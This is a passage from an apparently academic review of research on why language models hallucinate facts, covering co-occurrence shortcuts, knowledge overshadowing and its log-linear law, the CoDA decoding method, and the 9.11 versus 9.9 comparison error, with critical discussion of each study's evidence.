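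For the Toronto example, the more relevant comparison is between the words that determine the answer and those that co-occur with it. The difference in this model was small (0.160 against 0.179), and the two sets shared 44% of their words. The difference was larger in some other models, such as RoBERTa-large (0.136 against 0.216). All the models were small by present standards, and today's chatbots, unlike these models, predict each word only from the words before it. The study also measured which clues a model uses, not whether those clues lead it to a particular wrong answer.

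### How often the frequent partner wins

Kang and Choi tested four open models on facts from Wikidata, covering 41 kinds of relation, such as place of birth or owner, and examined the wrong answers. The models had trained on the Pile, a public collection of 800 gigabytes of text, so the researchers could count how many documents mentioned both names in each fact.

The largest model, GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, gave Google as the owner of Bell Labs, when the expected answer was Nokia. Bell Labs appears with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744. GPT-J also gave France as the country of origin of *La Promesse*, a Belgian film. The title appears with France in 3,420 documents and with Belgium in 87, but "la promesse" is also French for "the promise", so many of those documents may not be about the film.

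In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. This share was 15% when the right answer appeared in most of the documents about the subject, and 95% when it appeared in hardly any. Part of that increase would occur without any bias, because many wrong answers will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that almost never does. Kang and Choi give no figure for wrong answers chosen at random. The average co-occurrence rates are a better sign of bias. For the rarest facts, the rate with the subject was 26% for GPT-J's answers and 1% for the right answers, and random wrong answers would probably have a rate much lower than 26%.

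Kang and Choi also tested a rule that uses no language model. Among the possible answers to each kind of question, it picks the one that appears with the subject in the most documents. The rule got about 60% of the facts right, as many as GPT-J. A model could therefore do well on this test without learning which relation links the subject to the answer.

But GPT-J cannot always have followed that rule. If it had, every wrong answer would have been a name that appears with the subject at least as often as the right answer does. This was true of 38% of its errors, so most of them need another explanation.

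Larger models, including GPT-4, were more accurate overall but still did worse on facts whose two names rarely appear together. This is weaker evidence for a shortcut, because documents that mention both names often state the fact too. Kang and Choi tried to reduce the bias by removing up to half of the fine-tuning examples, starting with those whose names were most strongly linked. Compared with removing examples at random, this helped the model learn the rare facts in its training set, but made it worse at common ones and barely changed its answers to new questions.

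### Separating cause from correlation

Names often appear together because a fact connects them. Ottawa would appear with Canada less often if it were not the capital. The clearest test of co-occurrence as a cause would be to train models on the same number of sentences that name Ottawa as the capital and vary only how often Toronto appears with Canada, but this retraining is expensive. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) instead estimated the effect from existing text and mostly existing models.

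For each subject, they compared the name that appears with it most often with the next most frequent name. They adjusted for how often each pair appears together, using a standard formula from causal statistics:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_c P(Y | X, c) × P(c)

X is whether a name is the one that occurs most often with the subject, Y is whether the model gives that name as its answer, and c is the number of sentences containing both names, grouped into five ranges. The term do(X) means setting X directly instead of observing it. The estimated effect is the difference between the result when X is true and when it is false.

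The researchers included sentences that keep the subject but change the relation, such as "Paris is not the capital of" followed by a blank. A model that ignores the relation will still fill in "France". In BERT-base, being the name that occurs most often with the subject made a name 18.5 percentage points more likely to be the model's answer. The effect averaged 17.8 points in 25 similar models trained from different random starting points, and about zero in untrained models. In a version of RoBERTa that the researchers trained themselves, the effect was only 5.8 points, and the model was influenced more by which answers usually go with a given phrase, whatever the subject.

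The effect also varied greatly between relations. It was about 58 points for capitals and manufacturers, but only 2 points for places of birth and almost zero for occupations. The figure for capitals may not apply to the Toronto question, because in those sentences the model sees a city and has to name its country, and the Toronto question is the reverse. A city is usually in only one country, but a country has many cities that the model could name instead of its capital.

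The main weakness of the method is that it assumes no unmeasured factor affects both the word counts and the model's answers. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this from the data. The results for sentences with "not" also have another possible explanation. People usually deny things that someone might believe, so they are more likely to write "Toronto is not the capital of Canada" than "Toronto is not the capital of Peru". A model that completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France" may partly be imitating this habit.

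More recent work counts against the strongest version of the claim, that models ignore the relation. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) measured the layer at which each part of a prompt starts to control the model's answer. In models with four different architectures, the relation started to control the answer at an earlier layer than the entity did. So these models did use the relation, at least in the study's controlled prompts. Co-occurrence could still play a more limited role. A model could use the word "capital" to narrow the options to cities and then choose the city it most strongly associates with Canada.

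### Remembered statements in place of the text

Associations learned from the training data can also mislead a model when the user has supplied all the information it needs. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked models whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" is true, but it does not follow from "George Bush resided in Texas".

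To create pairs like this, the researchers replaced what the first sentence said about the people or things in it with a random alternative. "Yes" was then almost always the wrong answer, although a manual check found that the second sentence still followed in 9.6% of pairs. They also asked each model separately whether the second sentence was true. Models were about twice as likely to wrongly answer "yes" when they had classified the second sentence as true (1.9 times for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so later training on human ratings cannot explain their bias.

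The models also relied on a simpler statistic, word frequency, especially when they had no remembered statement to use. They were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to say wrongly that the second sentence followed from the first when the second had the more common wording. Relying on frequency often works because specific words tend to be rarer than general ones. For example, "sprint" is rarer than "run", and anyone who sprints also runs. But this rule doesn't take meaning into account, so it fails whenever a rare phrase does not imply a common one.

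These are faithfulness errors. The models tested by McKenna and colleagues often used a fact when they needed to reason from the text, whereas a model that answers "Toronto" has relied on a link between names instead of the fact it needed. The results therefore support the general idea that models take shortcuts through their training data, but they are not direct evidence about how models recall capitals.

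### Teaching a fact without stating it

If plain statements teach a model that two names go together, text that avoids pairing them might teach the fact better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the invented countries, such as Andoria, whose capitals Llama 3 8B had learned mostly as pairs of names. They wrote a second set of training passages that gave the same facts indirectly. In their example with real cities, a passage says that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is green. All three cities appear with France equally often, so the model has to use the colour to find the right one.

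The model again answered every direct question correctly. On multiple-choice questions, it scored 58.2% after the plain statements and 98.8% after the indirect passages. On questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, its score rose from 39% to 92.5%. The gain was smaller with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, where accuracy on questions that needed several facts rose from 61.3% to 74.6%.

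The researchers also located the two kinds of learning inside the model by undoing the training a few layers at a time. After training on plain statements, direct answers depended mainly on the middle layers, while multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. The researchers then reset the upper two-thirds of the layers to their original state and trained the model on the plain statements again. This raised accuracy on the two-fact questions to 51.2%, still far below the result for indirect text.

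This experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of word counts because the researchers controlled the training text. However, the indirect passages also gave the model practice in connecting two statements, which two-fact questions require, so some of the improvement may come from that practice. The study also covered only fine-tuning. In pretraining, the same fact appears in many forms, and this variety may already have some of the same effect as the indirect passages.

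### Popular wrong answers and confidence

Kang and Choi's study showed which wrong answers a model tends to give, but not how confident it was in them. Ni, Bi and colleagues measured both in *Popular but Wrong* (2025). They asked six models, including GPT-3.5, who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. Since they could not see the models' training data, they used Wikipedia to estimate how well known each answer was and how many articles mentioned it together with the subject of the question.

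Roughly 40–70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were better known than the right answer, depending on the topic, but only about 20–40% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer. For films, the median wrong answer appeared with the film in two articles, while the median right answer to the same questions appeared with it in five. Most of these errors therefore do not follow the Toronto pattern. Kang and Choi found the same for GPT-J.

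The basketball questions show why an answer's popularity should be considered separately from its link to the subject. GPT-3.5 repeated the same few cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. These cities were typically much better known than the right ones but had no special connection with the players. This looks more like guessing from little information about the players than like a misleading association with a particular name.

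When GPT-3.5 was wrong about a film or a song, it tended to assign a higher probability to its answer if that answer often appeared with the subject. The correlations were 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs, after adjusting for how well known the subject and the answer were. They were lower in the other five models, at 0.18–0.27 for films and 0.14–0.46 for songs. There was no consistent link for the third topic, players' birthplaces, where players and cities rarely appear in the same article. Ni and colleagues describe all these findings as correlations, not proof that popularity causes overconfidence.

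It is unclear how far this applies to more capable models. In the Qwen 2.5 family, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion weights did not weaken the link between confidence and association. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) gives some evidence in the other direction. It tested whether models had memorised the identification codes of concepts in ontologies, which are structured vocabularies for a field. The wrong answers of Pythia-12B and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to be codes of concepts that are common on the web, but those of GPT-4 did not. All the models were more accurate on codes that often appeared beside their concept's name. A better model may therefore still get rare facts wrong more often, but without favouring common answers. GPT-4 is now an old model, and none of these studies measured the wrong answers of the leading models of 2026.

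### When co-occurrence is a shortcut and when it is evidence

One objection is that words usually appear together for a reason. Kang and Choi's rule was right about 60% of the time, so it is a reasonable fallback when a model hasn't learned the answer. Ni and colleagues' results also support this objection. They predicted whether each answer was right using only the number of articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject. Their predictions were correct 79% of the time on average, compared with 77% using the model's own confidence and 83% using both.

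Co-occurrence goes with misplaced confidence but also helps to detect it, because right answers usually have even stronger links to the subject than wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 was right about a film's director, the median number of shared articles was nine, compared with two when it was wrong. A strong link is therefore a good reason to raise confidence in an answer, but not to treat the answer as certain. If an association is right 60% of the time, an answer based only on it deserves about 60% confidence. The six models gave their wrong answers an average confidence of 77%.

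Elazar and colleagues propose that the difference depends on whether the fact was in the training text. If the text did not include an Italian physicist's birthplace, guessing an Italian city is reasonable. If it did, relying on the name suggests that the model did not learn the fact properly. The distinction is useful but does not settle individual cases, because a model can be trained on a fact without retaining it. Such a model is in much the same position as one that was never trained on the fact, and the name may be the best evidence it has.

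A more informative test is whether the model can recognise the right answer. If it answers "Toronto" when asked directly but picks Ottawa from a list, it has probably retained something about the capital, so its first answer was not just a guess. Calderon and colleagues found that models could recognise answers they had failed to produce, and compared this to people's feeling that they would recognise an answer they cannot recall. But recognising Ottawa would not prove that the link with Toronto caused the error. The model might have had trouble recalling Ottawa anyway, and named Toronto only because it had to give some answer.

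Asking about a different relation is a better test of the association. Toronto is Canada's largest city, so a model that relies only on the link between the two names will answer "Toronto" whether asked for the largest city or the capital, and will be wrong about the capital. A model that uses the link as one piece of evidence should give different answers to the two questions. The test is not conclusive, because a model could know the largest city and still be guessing about the capital.

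## A famous singer in North Korea: frequent facts that suppress rarer ones

When a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea, a model names Kim Jong Un, who fits "North Korea" as the country's leader but is not a singer. The model's training text may contain only true statements about Kim, and it may also mention a real North Korean singer, such as Hyon Song-wol.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a frequent fact suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its wording. The example is only an illustration, because the paper does not name the model or count the relevant sentences in its training text. The same team first described the effect in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024).

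A model can learn from two sets of true statements, such as those in which "Happy New" leads to "Year" and those in which "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". If it has seen the first phrase far more often, it might complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The word "Groundhog" should rule that out, but it has lost its effect on the answer. Zhang and colleagues (2024) say that the rest of the prompt has overshadowed a word if deleting that word barely changes the model's probabilities for the next token.

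This goes further than the co-occurrence account of the Toronto error, which concerns only how strongly the wrong answer is associated with the subject. The singer example fits either account. The training sentences Zhang and colleagues show with it, such as "Kim Jong Un was born in North Korea", share little with the question except the country's name. A sentence like "A famous politician in North Korea is Kim Jong Un" would match their definition better.

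Overshadowing also differs from simple rarity because it depends on how frequent one fact is relative to another. On this account, a fact that appears in a million sentences could still overshadow a similar one that appears in 10,000.

### Popularity, length and the log-linear law

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ask a model about both facts. The recall rate, RR, is how often it answers correctly about the frequent fact. The hallucination rate, HR, is how often it gives that same answer to the question about the rarer fact. The *relative hallucination rate* is

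R = HR / RR

If a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, R is 50%. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model has learned the frequent fact. R excludes other errors, so completing "Happy Groundhog" with "Birthday" would not raise it.

Relative popularity is P = m/n, where m is the number of training statements in the frequent set and n is the number in the rarer set. Relative length compares the whole prompt with the part that distinguishes it:

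L = (length of shared part + length of distinguishing part) / length of distinguishing part

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. Zhang and colleagues also show a longer version that describes North Korea as "a country with a unique political system and limited global interaction", which raises L to 18 by the same count. In their illustration, the model answers the short version with Hyon Song-wol and the long one with Kim Jong Un.

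According to the *log-linear law*, R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of popularity, of length and of model size S:

R(P) = α log(P/P_c)

R(L) = β log(L/L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S/S_c)

The Greek letters and the values marked c are constants fitted to the data. Doubling P always adds the same amount to R, so a change from 5:1 to 10:1 should raise R as much as a change from 50:1 to 100:1. Each equation applies when the other two quantities are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues give no formula that combines all three.

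### Training on random sequences

Real text expresses the same fact in too many ways to count exactly, so Zhang and colleagues built artificial statements from tokens drawn at random from a model's vocabulary. In each group of statements, several sequences led to one answer and a single sequence led to another. The researchers varied P from 2:1 to 100:1 and L from 1 to 100, and used ten models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. In their plots, R rises from roughly 20% to 60% as P or L increases, and from roughly 20% to 40% as model size increases.

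This design adds a comparison the co-occurrence studies lacked. The rarer fact appears equally often in each group at every ratio, and only the number of frequent statements changes. Adding frequent statements made the models worse at the rarer fact, so the errors can't come only from how seldom it appeared.

The design also allows a shortcut, in the sense that Geirhos and colleagues defined. A model can ignore the distinguishing token and always give the group's frequent answer. It would then be right on five of every six training sequences at a ratio of 5:1, and on 100 of every 101 at 100:1.

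Some details of the experiment are unclear. Zhang and colleagues write that they trained every model from scratch, but in their appendix they give settings only for fine-tuning and describe fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on these sequences. They also give the dataset's size as both 19.6 million and 1.96 million tokens. Even the larger figure is tiny compared with the largest model's 13 billion weights, so that model probably had enough capacity to store the facts it got wrong.

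### Predicting errors on invented facts

The researchers next fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language. The tasks covered times, places, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. In one set of location questions, the answer was "Dubai" for five events and "Istanbul" for a sixth. The models tended to give the more common location whatever the event was.

The location task fits the definition of overshadowing only loosely, because the six statements describe unrelated events and share only the question "Where was this event location?" The models may have learned only which answer was most common, as Zucchet and colleagues' models did at first.

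Zhang and colleagues used the law they had fitted to random sequences to predict R on these tasks. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, or 4 percentage points when the actual rate is 50%. This accuracy is less impressive than it would otherwise be because the predictions probably used results from the new tasks. With P and L both held at 5, the plotted rates for models of different sizes run from roughly 15% to 35% on locations and from roughly 35% to 60% on negation. No single line can fit both, so the predictions must include some adjustment for each task, which the researchers do not describe. The result is therefore stronger evidence that R rises steadily within each task than that a developer could predict R before training.

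### OLMo and its training text

OLMo-7B is an open model with a public training corpus, Dolma, so researchers can compare its answers with its training text. When Zhang and colleagues asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. The researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in Dolma and no mentions of female ones.

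The count of zero is hard to believe for a corpus of three trillion tokens, and suggests that the search missed many ways of describing these scientists. It also leaves P undefined, since P = m/n and n is zero.

The paper reports only five such prompts, all chosen to show the error, and not all of them fit the account. When asked for male nurses, the model gave five names, four of them men's. Dolma mentions female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones, so the account predicts that the model would overlook "male", but it mostly followed that condition. The probe therefore gives examples of the proposed error but no estimate of how common it is.

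Zhang and colleagues could not count frequencies for commercial models, so they varied the length of the question. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When a longer description surrounded the word "dead", it answered 50%. This agrees with the law's prediction about length, but it is a single case. The question also contained the answer, so the model did not need to recall a rare fact.

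### Overgeneralisation as an explanation

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model learns the frequent pattern so well that it applies the pattern where it does not belong. To support this, they derive an upper limit on the model's error on new statements of the frequent kind. Leaving out constants, it has the form

true error ≤ training error + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

C measures how flexible the model is, and δ is the probability that the limit fails. The factor μ shrinks as L grows, under an assumption about how the model behaves late in training. More frequent statements and longer shared wording therefore both lower the limit, so the frequent pattern should carry over better to new examples. Hallucination also rises with the frequency of the statements and the length of their shared wording.

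However, the bound does not prove the law. It covers only the frequent statements, so it can't show that learning them harms the rarer ones. It also depends on m rather than the ratio m/n, so if a developer collected ten times as many statements of both kinds, the bound would fall even though P stayed the same. The last term shrinks with the square root of m, not with a logarithm, and the analysis treats model size as a constant.

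The 2024 paper has more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how much different training examples pushed a model's weights in the same direction, a sign that the model is learning a general pattern. This agreement rose and fell with the hallucination rate. Hallucination also increased when they raised *weight decay*, a setting that keeps weights small and often helps a model generalise.

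### Restoring the neglected word with CoDA

Repeating the rarer condition in a question, to keep the model from neglecting it, made little difference in the 2024 experiments. On a set of questions about celebrities, the hallucination rate of Llama 2 7B went from 82.7% to 83.3%.

Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a decoding method called CoDA (Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge), which changes how the model picks the next token and needs no further training. CoDA first masks the words of the prompt one at a time. For each word, it compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without that word, keeping only candidates at least 1% as probable as the top one.

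To help find a neglected word, CoDA combines two signs into one score. The first is that some candidates become more probable when the word is removed, which suggests that the rest of the prompt is driving the answer. The second is that some candidates make the shortlist only when the word is present, which suggests that it still has some influence.

Once it has identified a neglected word, it gives each candidate y a new score:

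log p(y | full prompt) − log p(y | prompt without the word)

It then picks the candidate with the highest score. Candidates that appear only with the full prompt have no second probability to subtract, so the method subtracts a small value taken from the other candidates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 50% and Hyon Song-wol 20% after the full question. Removing "singer" changes these to 60% and 2%. The word therefore slightly lowers Kim's probability but makes Hyon's ten times higher, so CoDA picks Hyon. This works only if the model has kept some link between Hyon and singing.

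The table compares CoDA with greedy decoding. The first three rows show the gains that Zhang and colleagues highlight, and the last three show results on ordinary tests of knowledge. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and gains are in percentage points.

| Test | Model | Greedy decoding | CoDA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap, proverbs | Llama 2 7B Chat | 28.8 | 41.9 | 13.1 |
| NQ-Swap | Llama 2 7B Chat | 8.5 | 26.8 | 18.3 |
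| Overshadow, random sequences | Mistral 7B | 21.6 | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 2 7B | 22.1 | 24.3 | 2.2 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 2 7B | 56.0 | 56.3 | 0.3 |
| MMLU | Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 41.2 | −1.5 |

Each highlighted gain is the best result on its test. Gains ranged from 5.5 to 11.2 points on the other parts of MemoTrap and with the other model.

The tests with large gains also provide little evidence about how well models recall facts. In MemoTrap, the model has to give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, such as "Actions speak louder than thoughts". NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a passage with another name and checks whether the model uses the passage. Both measure faithfulness to the prompt. The Overshadow result comes from random tokens. On ordinary factual questions CoDA made almost no difference, so either overshadowing causes few of those errors or CoDA fails to correct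 them.

### The shape of the curve

The law can hold only over a middle range. Its logarithm rises without limit, but R can't exceed 100%, even if a model always recalls the frequent fact. The law also gives negative rates when P is below P_c. Some of the team's earlier results lie outside the middle range. These are values of R, in percent, from the random sequences in the 2024 paper.

| Model | P = 10:1 | P = 25:1 | P = 50:1 | P = 100:1 |
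|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.3 | 88.1 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

For Mistral 7B, doubling P from 25:1 to 50:1 added 11.7 points, and doubling it again added 0.2.

A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%, would avoid both problems and still look almost straight in the middle. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) fitted one to a related measure, the accuracy of the scholarly references that models gave on 24 topics. For 16 models of known size, a sigmoid based on the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. The study measured recall, not suppression by a rival fact, so it makes a sigmoid plausible for R but does not test whether R follows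 one.

When R is measured may matter more than the shape of the curve. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights on similar random sequences and measured R after every pass through the data. R often approached 100% early in training and later fell to 0%.

Their explanation is that frequent sequences account for most of the model's prediction error at first, so training mostly improves predictions of those. Once the model has learned them, rarer sequences make up more of the remaining error, and the model begins to learn those too. On this view, overshadowing ends if training continues long enough.

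The direction of the law then depends on when training stops. With a higher P, overshadowing began earlier but ended sooner. This is partly because the researchers kept the dataset the same size, so a higher P left fewer rare facts to learn. Zhang and colleagues report that they trained their models until they converged, yet R stayed well above zero. Neither team explains the difference.

Commercial models may never reach the later stage for many facts, because pretraining usually involves few passes through the data. Huang and colleagues found that recovery took longer with larger datasets, which contained more rare facts. Overshadowing in a finished chatbot could therefore occur partly because the model has not trained enough on rare facts.

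### Larger models

The most surprising part of the law is the claim that frequent facts overshadow rarer ones more in larger models, because Li found that larger models generally know more rare facts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training text more efficiently and so absorb rare facts into common patterns.

Their 2024 results support this only weakly. Within the Pythia family, average R on random sequences was between 77% and 79% for the four smaller models and 82% for the largest. At 100:1, the smallest model had a higher rate than the largest. The differences between families are bigger, but their models also differ in design. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, larger models began overshadowing sooner but recovered faster, so a larger model could do worse early in training and better later.

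Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on more recent models in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*. They wrote several versions of the same multiple-choice questions, varying only how well known the wrong options were, as measured by Wikipedia page views. In the version where every wrong option was better known than the right one, larger Qwen 2.5 models were more accurate, but correct answers remained strongly associated with less popular choices. That association is largely a result of how this version was designed.

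Comparing accuracy across the two versions is more informative. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% when the wrong options were the best-known candidates and 44.9% when they were less well known than the right answer, so their popularity made almost no difference. In the same two versions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 58.7% and 67.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.4% and 64.6%. These stronger models were more accurate than Llama in both versions but scored about nine points lower when the wrong options were famous.

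Abdallah and colleagues argue that missing knowledge can't explain all of these errors. Across 22 open models, about 29% of the errors made with famous wrong options were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. But a model that guessed at random among four options would also get 25% of those questions right.

The drop in the stronger models is consistent with the claim that capable models can be more vulnerable to a popular competing name. But these models differ in many ways besides size, so the drop may not be due to size. Page views also measure how famous a name is, not how much wording two facts share, so a model could favour famous names without one particular fact overshadowing another.

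## 9.11 and 9.9: hallucinations from similar text in unrelated datasets

When users asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, some chatbots answered 9.11. The correct answer is 9.9, which equals 9.90. In *KSHSeek*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the question to seven chatbots, and only ERNIE Bot answered correctly. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude were among the six that failed.

Wang and colleagues attribute the error to true text about other subjects, such as software versions and book sections, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. A model that has read a lot of this text may learn that order and apply it to ordinary numbers. The misleading text here comes from a different field, whereas in the North Korean singer example the competing facts shared most of their wording.

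They call such errors *knowledge-shortcut hallucinations* and treat them as a separate class, caused by correct data. They credit the term "knowledge shortcut" to the 2022 study of BERT by Li, Li and colleagues. They did not test the version-number explanation, for example by training a model on text without version numbers, so the evidence for it has to come from other work.

### Why a model might choose 9.11

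The research organisation Transluce reported in 2024 that the error involved units inside a model tied to dates and Bible verses. This fits the explanation, because dates and verses are ordered like version numbers. 11 September comes after 9 September, and Matthew 9:11 comes after Matthew 9:9.

There is also evidence that models mix different readings of the same digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. Numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. The number of digit changes needed to turn one number into the other explained 21%, and the two measures together explained 73%. When the prompt marked the digits as integers, the share explained by digit changes fell to 16%. So an unwanted reading can still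 affect a model's answer when the context rules it out. These tests did not include decimals or version numbers.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, attributes the error to tokenization instead. A model often receives 9.11 as three tokens (9, the point and 11) and 9.9 as 9, the point and 9, and then compares 11 with 9. This explanation is largely compatible with the one based on version numbers, which would explain why a model that treats 11 as a unit because of its tokens also learned that comparing such units gives the right order.

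A third proposal is that models store numbers digit by digit instead of by size. According to *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Llama 3 8B was right 94% of the time when two whole numbers differed only in the units, and 92% when they differed only in the hundreds. If it had compared overall sizes, the hundreds should have been easier. But storing numbers digit by digit does not explain the error by itself. Comparing 9.11 and 9.9 digit by digit from the left gives the right answer, because the first digit after the decimal point is 1 in 9.11 and 9 in 9.9.

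Models sometimes write out the faulty rule. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B compares 9.11 with 9.8 and reasons that "11 is greater than 8". In *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025), a much smaller DeepSeek model correctly ranks 8.9 above 8.11 after rewriting 8.9 as 8.90. The two models differ in the procedure they used, and neither needed a fact from its training text about the numbers it compared.

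*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), the most detailed study of the error, complicates all of these explanations. It found that Llama 3.1 8B wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but got it right in a plainer layout. Copying one middle layer's attention patterns from the plain layout to the question-and-answer format fixed the error, and copying them the other way produced it. This is causal evidence about where the model's processing of the two formats diverges. It also suggests that tokens can't be the whole explanation, since the numbers were the same in both.

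Sandoval then tried four more pairs. The model made the error on only one, 10.9 and 10.11, and the repair did not fix it. The model correctly ranked 8.7 above 8.12 in both formats. If it had been applying a general rule from version numbers, or comparing the tokens 7 and 12, it should have got that pair wrong too. The error in this model may therefore be related to 9.11 in particular, perhaps because it is familiar as a date, although five pairs and one model are too few to settle this. The paper's broader claim, that even-numbered attention heads compare numbers and odd-numbered ones do not, needs replication, because the numbering of heads is essentially arbitrary.

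A model can also encode the right comparison internally and not use it in its answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models answered 50–70% correctly, while linear probes identified the larger number 93–99% of the time. The models made no errors on the tested pairs when both numbers were in the same notation. Llama 3.1 8B was one of these models, which is another sign that its failure on 9.11 is unusual.

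The evidence for shortcuts is better in a different kind of comparison. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare two entities by a numerical property and found that their choices sometimes followed surface cues that conflicted with their own numerical estimates. This happened less often when the prompt told them to think first, mainly because they relied more on their estimates rather than because the estimates improved.

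### Is it a factual error?

Current models get the original question right. In Opper's undated poll *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3 all answered correctly. So did some smaller or older models in a similar poll by Opper, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. These results are weak evidence that the models compare decimals better in general, because the question became famous and its answer may be in their training data.

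For that reason, the blog post *Which one is larger?* (2025) used 3.11 and 3.9 instead. In August 2025, only three of the ten combinations of model and setting passed, with one recorded attempt each. GPT-5 failed without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, its answer was that 3.9 is the larger decimal but Python 3.11 is a later version than Python 3.9, followed by a question about which the user meant. The blogger conceded that the question was badly designed.

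Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, tested for the opposite mistake, reading version numbers as decimals, by asking "which version is bigger: 9.9 or 9.11". Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9, which is wrong for versions. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 9.11 but explained it as if the versions were decimals. Both models had answered the ordinary decimal question correctly. They may have learned to favour the decimal reading without getting better at telling when it applies, in which case one shortcut had replaced another.

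The prompt that Wang and colleagues used contained the word "number", so 9.11 was the wrong answer. Whether the error counts as a factual hallucination depends partly on the definition. The answer contradicts arithmetic, but the model has to apply a rule instead of recalling a fact. The error is closer to GPT-3's wrong multiplication, which Lin and colleagues contrasted with imitative falsehoods. If the version-number explanation is right, the error is a good example of shortcut learning as Geirhos and colleagues defined it, but a poor example of an association displacing a stored fact.

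This difference also affects the remedy. Reasoning in steps can help because the question contains everything the model needs, as it does when a model is asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Wang and colleagues report that two models that reason this way, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, reached the right answer, though o1 gave the wrong one first.

### Finding and removing similar rows

Wang and colleagues used reading passages instead of numbers in their experiments. Each row of their data contains a context, a question and an answer, and the answer usually appears in the context. They count a wrong answer as a knowledge-shortcut hallucination if it contains a word that is absent from the context and the question but present in highly similar rows of other datasets. If the wrong answer comes from the context, or from neither the context nor those similar rows, they attribute it to other causes.

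This definition excludes their own opening example. The wrong answer "9.11" is in the question, so it could not count.

They used four datasets: 11,679 rows on science, 7,000 on finance, 14,000 on general trivia and 14,453 on basketball. They measured the similarity of two rows in two ways. Jaccard similarity is the number of words the rows share, divided by the number of different words in both together:

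J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

TF-IDF similarity gives more weight to words that are frequent in one row but rare elsewhere. The weight of word t in row d is

(count of t in d / number of words in d) × log(N / (1 + n_t))

where N is the number of rows and n_t is the number of rows that contain t.

The pruning algorithm takes one dataset as its reference, here the science questions, and looks for rows to delete in the others. For every science row, it finds the 50 most similar rows in each other dataset by each measure. It then forms two groups for each measure. The high-frequency group, G_HF, holds the rows that turn up in the most of these lists, and the high-value group, G_HV, holds the rows with the highest similarity scores. The size of each group is 0.6% of the dataset. The rows to delete are

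R = Set(0.4 G_HF + 0.1 G_HV)

where "Set" means that a row chosen twice counts once. For the 7,000 finance rows, each group has 42 members. Taking 40% of one and 10% of the other, for both measures, gives about 42 rows before duplicates come out. The algorithm deleted 38.

It also deleted 74 trivia rows and 77 basketball rows, so each of the three datasets lost about 0.5%. It deleted nothing from the science data. Unlike deduplication, this method removes rows that share words with rows on another subject, though their meanings may be quite different.

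### The detector and the accessory organs

The detector then looks for knowledge-shortcut hallucinations in five steps:

1. Find the training row most similar to the test question and its context.
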